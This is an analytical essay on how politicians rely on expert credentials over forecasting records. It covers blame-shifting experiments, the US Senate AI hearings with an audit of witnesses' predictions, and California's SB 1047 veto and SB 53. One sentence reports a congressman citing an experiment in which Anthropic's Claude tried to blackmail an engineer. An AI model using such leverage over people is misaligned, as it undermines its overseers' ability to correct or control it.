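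Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that delegating a choice shifts blame even when the intermediary has only unfair options. Players punished decision-makers less for passing on a choice between two unfair splits than for choosing one themselves, and they punished the powerless intermediary more. An official who narrows the options and then asks an expert panel to choose among them might also receive less blame.

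Trying to shift blame can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the decision-maker always made the choice, but in some groups a spokesperson announced it. When there was room to shift blame, recipients of an unfair split punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson had delivered the news. The spokesperson's style of delivery accounted for the extra punishment, so the result may not apply to every messenger. Still, an official who has a professor present a decision the official has already made may not escape blame.

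In the variant with a die, decision-makers lost 4.64 points when they chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 when a roll of the die produced it, so leaving the choice to chance reduced the blame, but much less than leaving it to a person did. Perhaps an official who followed the median of a forecasting panel would likewise get less protection than one who followed a famous professor. That is a guess, because these students were dividing money and had no forecasts to weigh.

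In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the best option for the organisation and chooses one that protects him or her. The managers said that, on average, 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of the ten were.

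These numbers depend on who answered and how frank they were. Managers passed the invitation down, and the researchers estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 people received it. Superiors who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it, and people tend to under-report behaviour of this kind, so the researchers think the true figure is higher. But managers annoyed by a culture of blame may have been especially keen to reply, which would make the reported figure too high.

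The managers' own examples had little to do with experts. Of the 298 relevant examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to superiors. One manager hired an internal candidate under pressure from above, despite being fairly confident that an outsider would do the job better. The survey's introduction describes managers who hire consultants as scapegoats after making up their minds, but respondents were not asked how often this happened. The 327 managers who said that local politicians directly influenced their work did not report more defensive decisions than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that closeness to politics makes officials protect themselves, although a manager who works with politicians may face much less scrutiny than a minister.

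Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams tried to learn from failures instead of looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), but a later experiment makes a causal link more plausible. In *Coping with uncertainty* (2025), Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues asked 315 managers in a large organisation to respond to imagined situations. Managers made more defensive decisions when people on the team did not feel safe taking risks and the leader did not seem authentic. Fixing either problem reduced defensive decisions as much as fixing both. Dedication to public service may not help much, since *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022), a survey of 144 German public financial managers, found no significant direct link between such dedication and defensive decisions.

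### Confidence as a substitute for a record

Credentials and a confident manner are signs of expertise that people can see without knowing an adviser's record. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers' forecasts of the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other, like Adams in the earlier example, was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, reported that students believed the overconfident adviser was right more often even when this was false. Price and Stone called this use of confidence as a sign of expertise the confidence heuristic.

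Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how people use advice when they can check the adviser's accuracy. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from five photographs. Each participant had an adviser who was either right or wrong every time, and who claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% sure. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never did, and some could pay to find out. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means adopting it completely.

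| | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free feedback** | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| **No feedback** | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |

When people got free feedback, they followed the accurate advisers, and the difference in how much they followed confident and unsure advisers was small enough to be due to chance. They gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Without feedback, they followed the confident advisers, and accuracy had no effect because they couldn't see it. Barefoot's jury was in roughly this position when it heard Grigson testify.

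The participants who had to pay for feedback are the most relevant, because track records usually take some effort to obtain. Each check cost one lottery ticket, and a participant could win at most two tickets per photograph. Among those with an unsure adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So participants were less likely to check the adviser who was more likely to sway them. Those who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards an unsure one. Among buyers, the adviser's confidence made no difference, though people who choose to check may differ from the rest in other ways.

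Advisers do not need to sound certain to persuade people, so experts have little reason to fear that adding an honest range to a forecast will cost them influence. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports twelve pre-registered studies with 17,615 participants. Some participants got a single best guess, such as a total of 45 points in a football game. Others also got a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In eleven of the studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. Seeing the adviser's past performance did not change this. In most of the studies the adviser was a statistical model, so there is less evidence about human experts.

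People may even rely too much on accuracy when they can see it. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023), some participants made reports and others evaluated them. The evaluators overreacted to whether a report turned out to be right, and mistook accuracy for honesty. This gave the reporters less reason to misreport, so the evaluators received better information. Officials who paid attention to forecasters' track records might similarly encourage better forecasts, even if they judged the records crudely.

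Few of these experiments offered people anything like a credential. Nyarko, Schotter and Sopher (2005), in *On the informational content of advice*, came closest by auctioning advice along with a demographic profile of each adviser. Bidders disagreed about who the best advisers were, although advice from economists had the highest average price. They bid significantly more for data than for advice, which suggests that people do not always prefer an expert to evidence.

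Track records help only if the outcomes are clear. In a study of how people judge financial advisers over time, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that almost two-thirds of participants used unclear advice to confirm what they already believed about an adviser. Since predictions about AI are often vague, someone who admires Hinton or LeCun can watch several years of events without changing that opinion.

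### How far the results apply to officials

Most people in these experiments were students or online workers who decided alone, with a few dollars at stake, whereas officials have staff, more time and critics who will examine their decisions.

The results on feedback probably apply well to officials, since they depend mostly on what people could see. An official listening to an AI expert is usually in the position of Sah's no-feedback group, because few predictions about AI have come due. People who got free feedback mostly used it, so less psychology is needed to explain the reliance on credentials. Staff can find and score old predictions with very little work relative to the stakes of a major law, but they may not think to do so when a witness sounds certain. A rule requiring them to check every witness would mean they don't have to rely on instinct.

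The coin-flip result applies less directly because officials rarely see any record for an AI expert. Reading too much into a short record will become a problem only when records are common. Staff with some statistical training should also be able to spot a lucky streak if they know how many forecasters there were, since the students who saw the diagram did so without being statisticians.

Blame is harder to judge because the Zurich decision-makers gave the choice away, whereas an official who takes advice still makes the decision. Journalists can also find out when the official made it and who picked the expert. Public scrutiny could therefore weaken the protection that an expert gives, especially if the expert arrived after the decision, but it could also increase the official's need for protection. To test directly whether credentials protect officials better than forecasting records do,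 researchers could ask people how much they blame an official for a failed policy, when the official had followed either an eminent adviser with a poor record or an obscure adviser with a good one. None of these experiments did this, so the claim that credentials protect better still rests mainly on argument and on cases like those in the courts.

In laboratory experiments, people often give advice too little weight. Participants in *Receiving other people's advice* gave their own opinions more weight than an adviser's, and those who knew more discounted advice more heavily. Participants also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinions. An official with settled views and a knowledgeable staff may set aside unwelcome forecasts, as the Michigan hospital administrators did. A senator who has already decided whether to regulate AI would then be least influenced by the witness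 who disagrees most.

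## The US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months before the first hearing, and few senators knew much about the technology. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to regulate it anyway.

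Legislators in this position have to rely on other people, so the hearings are useful evidence of what senators looked for in an expert. Readers can also roughly check the witnesses' predictions, because the witnesses spoke on the record and some of the dates they gave have now passed.

### Who testified

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. They covered general rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses and gives each a category.

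| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Both technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Leach, an open critic of the technology industry, labels eight of the 21 witnesses as belonging to the industry alone. Adding the people she places in both industry and research makes 11, just over half, and adding the two former insiders makes 13. These counts support a weaker claim than hers that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The mixed group includes Bengio, who is mainly an academic, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who has founded AI companies but is best known for criticising the leading ones.

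Companies were more prominent at the early hearings. Five of the nine witnesses in 2023 came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. At the 2024 hearing on deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people), three of the four witnesses ran companies that make or detect them. No federal official appeared at any of the six hearings. The witnesses were executives, professors, former employees and one state official, and none of the positions that Leach lists involved forecasting.

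### How committees choose witnesses

A committee's chair makes the final decision on who testifies, after staff suggest names and members of the majority party make recommendations. Since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You studied 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were federal officials, about 9% came from corporations, and about 8% came from universities and think tanks.

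The majority wants different things from witnesses depending on how far it has got with a law. Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a particular bill with hearings not tied to one. When there was no bill, committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and company representatives, who can explain a subject. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses from a wider range of groups, especially trade unions, trade associations and membership organisations. Those witnesses can tell members who will support the bill and who will oppose it.

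When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of House committee witnesses from federal agencies was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from universities and think tanks was about two points higher. Committees cut back on officials mainly in hearings on issues the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. Officials know much the same about a subject whichever party controls the House, so committees seem to have chosen experts partly by whose side they were on.

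Blumenthal called no federal officials to his Senate AI hearings, even though he belonged to the president's party, which should have made officials more welcome. This was probably because no agency was in charge of AI, and senators were discussing whether to create one.

Ban and colleagues also counted keywords in House transcripts to measure how much "analytical information" witnesses gave, meaning claims about a policy that evidence could disprove. Officials and researchers used the most of these keywords, and citizens who represented no organisation were among those who used the fewest. Officials used about 32 more than these citizens in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The count measures analytical language rather than accuracy, so a witness who was always wrong could still score well.

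Finding good witnesses also takes staff who know the field. Until 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies and helped committees judge competing scientific opinions. After the new Republican majority in the House abolished it, the share of researchers among witnesses fell by at least 24% in the two House committees that had relied on it most. Such an office could check what a witness predicted five years ago.

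Committees use hearings for more than gathering information. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, argues that members use witnesses to promote their party's agenda and to justify decisions to colleagues, the press and voters. One of its examples is Blumenthal, who said at the end of a hearing in September 2023 that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". He was referring to the plan for AI legislation that he had drawn up with Hawley. Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

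There is some evidence that the testimony changed Blumenthal's mind, though he may have been collecting endorsements. When he opened the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, he proposed testing, disclosure and legal liability but no new agency, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman and Marcus told senators to create an agency, while Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, advised against it. On 25 July, before that day's witnesses spoke, Blumenthal said the country needed one. He had also met some witnesses in private, so the public record shows only part of what influenced him. Congress has still not created the agency. Whether politicians use experts to justify decisions is easier to examine in California, where the governor announced an expert group as he vetoed an AI safety bill.

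### What senators asked the experts about

Politicians sometimes say outright that they treat credentials as a sign of accuracy. Ban and colleagues describe a Senate hearing on the coronavirus in March 2020 at which the chairman, Lamar Alexander, went through the careers of four health officials. He said he did this because anyone looking for accurate information should be able to get it from them. Blumenthal introduced his July 2023 panel similarly. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he called it one of the most distinguished he had seen in 12 years in Congress and said that listing all of Bengio's awards would take the rest of the afternoon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began his written testimony by mentioning his more than 40 years of experience (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies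 on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

Senators also asked witnesses about their financial interests, another of Goldman's five sources of evidence. Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI. Hawley pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how much of the company Google owned. Amodei guessed that the percentage was in the "low double digits" and agreed that a press report of a $300 million investment sounded broadly right.

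The senators showed much less interest in track records. None of the first nine to question the witnesses on 16 May asked how an earlier prediction had turned out. The subject did not come up in the two main rounds of questions on 25 July, although the senators had several chances to raise it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced Gary Marcus by crediting him with anticipating many of AI's limitations "decades in advance". This was a claim about Marcus's track record, but nobody asked for examples. Staff could have found both good and bad ones. Marcus had long warned that systems like ChatGPT would make things up, and they did. But he had also published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on deep learning.

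Blumenthal then read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered with his views on employment, and Marcus pointed out that this was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but nobody asked whether he still believed his earlier statement.

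Bengio's testimony gave senators their best chance to question an expert's forecasting record. He volunteered that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could be a few years or decades away. By his own account, his old forecast had probably been badly wrong. A senator could have asked what he had learned from the mistake, or why the new estimate deserved more trust than the old one. Blumenthal instead treated the shorter estimates as a reason to hurry.

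Blumenthal drew a similar lesson, that people underestimate human ingenuity, from a story in Russell's written testimony. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent in his field, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Someone deciding how much to rely on three eminent scientists could also have taken Rutherford's mistake as a reason for caution.

The senators mostly wanted to know what rules to write, which was reasonable, since a person can give good advice on testing or labelling without being able to predict anything. Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, and Hawley ended the July hearing by asking for each person's top recommendations. When Hawley did ask for a forecast, he asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production. Amodei replied that he was not an economist and that the effect was hard to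 forecast, but that a very large fraction of the chips passed through Taiwan.

### How claims lost their qualifiers

Leach found that senators often repeated the industry's claims but left out the uncertainty. Altman, for example, told the May hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not do this. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses".

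This does happen, but Leach's evidence does not show how often, because she chose representative passages and did not count the times senators kept a qualifier. The order of events also complicates her account of influence. In another of her examples, Dick Durbin, the chairman of the full committee, spoke in May about AI's enormous potential before any witness had spoken. Blumenthal had also mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening remarks that day. Both men may have picked up these ideas from companies in earlier meetings, or from the news.

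Extravagant claims came from academia as well as from companies. Russell told senators that AI matching or exceeding human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach points out that this is 222 times the value of the entire US stock market and that Russell did not explain it at the hearing. Russell had explained a similar figure in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as the present value of raising everyone on Earth to a rich country's standard of living. It is an estimate of what success would be worth, not of whether or when success will come.

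Warnings also lost their qualifiers, a change Leach does not discuss. Amodei told the July hearing that, if current trends continued, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would be able to help many more people carry out biological attacks. Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, gave the timeline in his opening remarks as two years, perhaps less, and attributed it to "a number of you". Later in the hearing, on the separate subject of superhuman AI, he said he thought all the witnesses agreed that it was "perhaps just a couple of years away".

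None of the witnesses had made the forecast that Blumenthal, the chair, attributed to them. Amodei replied that the risks from truly autonomous AI were more than two or three years off, though possibly not a lot more. Bengio said it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict". The witnesses corrected Blumenthal politely, but a viewer who saw only a clip of him would have thought the forecast was theirs.

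### Auditing the 2023 testimony

A prediction can be scored if it includes a checkable event, a deadline, and either a probability or a flat claim that the event will happen. The table applies this test to eight claims from the May and July hearings that included a date or a span of years.

| Claim | Date implied | Can it be scored? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: AGI in "maybe" 50 years | About 2073 | No, without a test for AGI | Open |
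| Marcus: people will laugh at how unreliable today's AI was | About 2043 | No, nothing to measure | Open |
| Altman: AI disinformation is a significant concern for the next election | November 2024 | No, a worry and not a prediction | Fakes appeared, with no measurable effect on the result |
| Montgomery: IBM will train 30 million people in new skills | 2030 | Yes | Open |
| Amodei: substantial risk that AI can supply the missing knowledge for biological attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Partly | Companies could no longer rule out serious help |
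| Amodei: truly autonomous AI perhaps not much later than that | After mid-2026 | No | Open |
| Amodei: moving chip factories to the US takes five to seven years | 2028 to 2030 | Partly, depending on which factories | One large plant in Arizona has opened |
| Bengio: human-level AI in a few years or a couple of decades | Roughly 2026 to 2043 | Barely | Open |

Only Montgomery's claim can be clearly scored, and it is a company's promise about its own training programme, which is little evidence of how well she can predict AI. Bengio's range honestly described his uncertainty, but it was so wide that almost nothing before the 2040s could count against it. Marcus offered his 50 years as a figure of speech ("maybe let's say"). It looks very late compared with current estimates, most of which fall in the 2030s, but nobody can score it yet.

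Altman's concern about the 2024 election shows why it is hard to judge whether a worry was right. In January 2024 an automated call imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. After the November election, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result, but said there was too little data on voters' behaviour to settle the question. People could cite the call as evidence that Altman was right to worry, or the researchers' finding as evidence that he had exaggerated.

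Amodei's warning about biology is the only important prediction on the list whose deadline has passed. In May 2025, two months before his two-to-three-year window opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The company said it had not established that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological weapons, but could no longer rule it out. In July 2025 OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

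Amodei's timing was good, and a senator who remembered his testimony would have had some reason in 2025 to take him more seriously. Whether the prediction came true is less clear. He had spoken of AI filling in "all the missing pieces", and neither company claimed that much when it introduced its safeguards. The companies also set the thresholds and ran many of the tests themselves, so Amodei's own firm was helping to judge his forecast. A lack of attacks would not show that he was wrong, because he was predicting what AI would make possible.

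Even if everyone agreed on the outcome, his score would depend on what probability he meant by "substantial risk". At 20%, his Brier score would be 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it did not. At 60%, the scores would be 0.16 and 0.36. Nobody asked him for a number and he never gave one, so there is no way to tell whether he did better than someone who always answers 50%.

Blumenthal's staff could have asked each witness in writing for the probability that, by July 2026, at least one leading AI developer would report that its model gave untrained people substantial help with biological weapons. The answers would have shown in 2023 how far the witnesses disagreed, and would now be part of their track records.

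Most of the other predictions had no date. Altman expected "far greater jobs" in the end, and Russell expected AI to produce most of America's economic output if things went as planned. Amodei thought a system would probably pass its safety tests at some point and then turn out to be unsafe. A few undated claims can still be given some credit because they pointed clearly in one direction. Marcus told senators that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found about 50 news websites written by bots, and that there would be "much, much more of that". By 2025 NewsGuard had counted more than a thousand. Marcus also said that finely targeted advertising was definitely coming to AI, just after Altman had said that OpenAI did not have an ad-based business model. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, although chatbot ads are not necessarily finely targeted.

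At the May hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota cited one of the day's most easily checked forecasts, a Northwestern University prediction that by 2025 the United States would have lost a third of the newspapers it had two decades earlier. Northwestern's later counts show that the prediction was correct. The university could check it by counting the newspapers on its list, but nobody at the hearings had an agreed way to measure progress towards human-level AI.

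### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a separate series of nine meetings, the AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. The guests at the first included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. This was the kind of agreement Goldman warned about, because people raising their hands in front of famous colleagues are hardly giving independent opinions. The question was also so broad that people who wanted very different laws could all say yes.

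The eighth forum, in December, covered "doomsday scenarios". Schumer reportedly asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. This was perhaps the closest senators came in 2023 to asking experts for a numerical forecast, but experts can never build a track record by forecasting such an event. People also use the term for anything from extinction to a permanent loss of human control, often with no deadline, so two guests who gave the same figure might have meant different things.

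Asking was still somewhat useful, because if one guest says 1% and another says 50%, a senator learns how much they disagree, which polite prepared statements can hide. But the press and the public could not attend, and Schumer's office published the guests' written statements without a transcript, so outsiders cannot compare the numbers with anything those guests predicted later. If Schumer had also asked for probabilities on a dozen questions that would be settled by the end of 2025, and kept the answers, the Senate could now score forecasts from some of the best-known people in the field.

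### Whether the questions changed

In June 2025 a House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it member by member in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Much of it concerned chip smuggling, market share and the need to beat China, but some members raised subjects that had sounded like science fiction two years earlier. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked what would happen when AI systems could do their own research and development. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii raised superintelligence but left no time for an answer.

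The members had clearly learned more about AI, and their questions referred to particular experiments instead of films. The one exception was Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, who illustrated the danger with a clip he said came from *The Matrix*, though Mowshowitz says it didn't.

Their questions about predictions had improved less. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. In Mowshowitz's account, the members who spoke next turned to chips, immigration and information warfare, and none asked Clark how confident he was or how anyone would recognise such a system. When Shontel Brown of Ohio asked about workers losing their jobs, Clark talked about helping people adjust. Mowshowitz complained that Clark spoke as if Amodei, his chief executive, had not recently predicted that AI would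 automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nobody on the committee brought up that forecast, which was unusually definite.

By October 2026, questions at the New York City Council's hearing had come to include the size of the risk itself. The period covered by Clark's prediction has already begun, and AI now leads far more of Anthropic's research than it did when he testified. But there is no agreed test for "a country of geniuses", so next spring Clark could declare his prediction correct and a critic could use the same evidence to call it a failure.

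## California's AI safety bill and its expert working group

In September 2024, California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom an AI safety bill called SB 1047. Some of the most honoured researchers in the field wanted him to sign it, and others with equally strong credentials wanted him to veto it. Unlike senators holding a hearing, he had to choose between the experts.

### SB 1047 and the researchers on each side

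Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, a scale that no company was then known to have reached. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model and to be able to shut it down completely. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill also required outside audits and set up a state board to update the rules. If a model killed or injured people, its developer could have had to pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, according to a later comparison of bills in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's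 *SB 53* (2025).

Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Russell joined them in a letter calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep learning boom, opposed the bill. She wrote in *Fortune* that it would penalise developers, stifle open-source work (models published for anyone to use and change) and hold back academic research. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, objected that it regulated a technology instead of harmful uses of it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that developers would stop work if the law held them liable for what other people did with their products.

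Newsom could not settle this by comparing credentials. Two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award supported the bill, but a two-to-one split is very weak evidence. Comparing financial interests did not clearly favour either side. Li had recently co-founded an AI company, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped to sponsor the bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems, and gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

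Companies also disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), while Anthropic concluded, after Wiener amended it, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Wiener responded to worries about start-ups by saying that most would never spend enough to fall under the bill, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

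### The veto and the experts who came with it

In mid-September Newsom told a technology conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

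Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase, but it seems to mean a study of how fast AI is improving and where that is leading, which would be close to a forecast.

On the same day, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named the people who would help provide what Newsom had asked for, calling them "the world's leading experts on GenAI" (generative AI, which produces text and images). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, introduced as the "godmother of AI"; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Chayes,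 dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. The announcement listed their posts and a committee membership but did not mention how well any of them had predicted the progress of AI, although such predictions were a large part of Newsom's request.

Wiener also appealed to experts in his reply. In a California Senate press release, he objected to any suggestion that the bill lacked evidence, because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. Neither politician could win the argument by naming eminent supporters, since both had them.

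### Boswell's three uses of expertise

Political scientist Christina Boswell, who studied how British, German and European Union officials used immigration research, distinguishes three uses of expertise in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). Officials may use it to solve a problem, in which case the findings can change what they do. They may use it to gain legitimacy, since visibly consulting experts makes an organisation look more competent. Or they may use it to support a position they have already taken, usually against a rival. The events in California include examples of all three.

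| Use of expertise | Events in California |
|---|---|
| To solve a problem | The group's study of disclosure, audits and incident reports; Wiener's changes to his next bill after reading it |
| To gain legitimacy | The announcement of the group's leaders on the day of the veto; their endorsement of the law that Newsom signed a year later |
| To support a position already taken | Newsom's appeal to missing analysis as a reason for the veto; Wiener's appeal to "leading AI minds" |

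Newsom's veto was not an act of deference. He had publicly expressed his doubts about the bill before he named the group, and he vetoed it almost nine months before the group's final report. He may have relied on Li's published arguments, but he must have had some reason other than deference for choosing her over Hinton and Bengio.

Legitimacy seems to have mattered to Newsom throughout. In December 2025, well after the dispute over SB 1047 had ended, his office announced partnerships with "the best and brightest tech policy experts" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts*, 2025).

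### What the working group concluded

The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) does not support or oppose any bill. The group consulted people who disagreed with one another. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe, both reviewed the draft.

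Bommasani and colleagues took a broader view of evidence than Newsom, who had contrasted SB 1047 with laws on "specific, known risks". They counted predictions, computer simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside harms that have already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. Evidence of serious risks had also grown since the veto, they wrote, citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They warned that the opportunity to regulate might not last, and that if the people most worried about AI were right, the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely severe.

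The working group produced little trajectory analysis. It described recent improvements and noted that the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. It reported that experts disagree about whether future progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that partial evidence supports each view. Some experts thought that dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks were decades away, while others thought that society-wide harm could come within months. The group gave no probabilities and did not try to find out which of these experts had been right before.

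That omission stands out because the same report relies on a scored forecasting record elsewhere. To show that modelling can be useful to policymakers, Bommasani and colleagues cited research finding that ExxonMobil's scientists had predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. Researchers could calculate those figures only because the company's old projections were specific enough to compare with later temperatures, and most statements about the future of AI are too vague to check in this way.

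### How much of the advice became law

Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. Its early version in 2025 included protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing centre for researchers. After the final report came out, he added rules on disclosure and incident reports. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given him the go-ahead. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

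| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's report | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers write one and publish an edited copy | Companies should disclose safety practices and test results | Large developers publish a plan, and a report with each new model |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Third-party assessment is essential | No audits; large developers state how far outsiders took part |
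| Independent researchers | No protection | Legal protection for testing in good faith | No protection |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection, with contractors as an option | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Compulsory for developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the public may also report |
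| Which models | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | Thresholds that fit the law's purpose and can change | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release | No recommendation | No ban |

On one reading, the group gave Newsom political cover for a veto he had made on other grounds. Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* describes the veto as siding with technology companies that found the requirements too rigid. A governor who vetoes a safety bill also risks heavy blame if a disaster follows, and a panel of famous researchers offers some protection from that blame. Newsom made a prominent opponent of the bill one of the group's three leaders, though he could have added Bengio or Russell as a fourth.

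The final law fits this reading quite well. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored where people used them. SB 53 does the same, and he signed it. Perhaps he could accept a badly targeted law that required only paperwork, but that would mean the burden of the rules mattered more to him than the objections he had put first.

On the other reading, the group made a substantive contribution. Its members undercut part of the veto message by treating predictions as evidence and reporting that the risks had become better documented. Wiener rewrote his bill in response. Legislative staff justified each new clause with passages from the report, and legislators copied some of its principles almost word for word into the opening of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in the California Governor's Office's *Governor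 Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law moved California towards the principles they had outlined.

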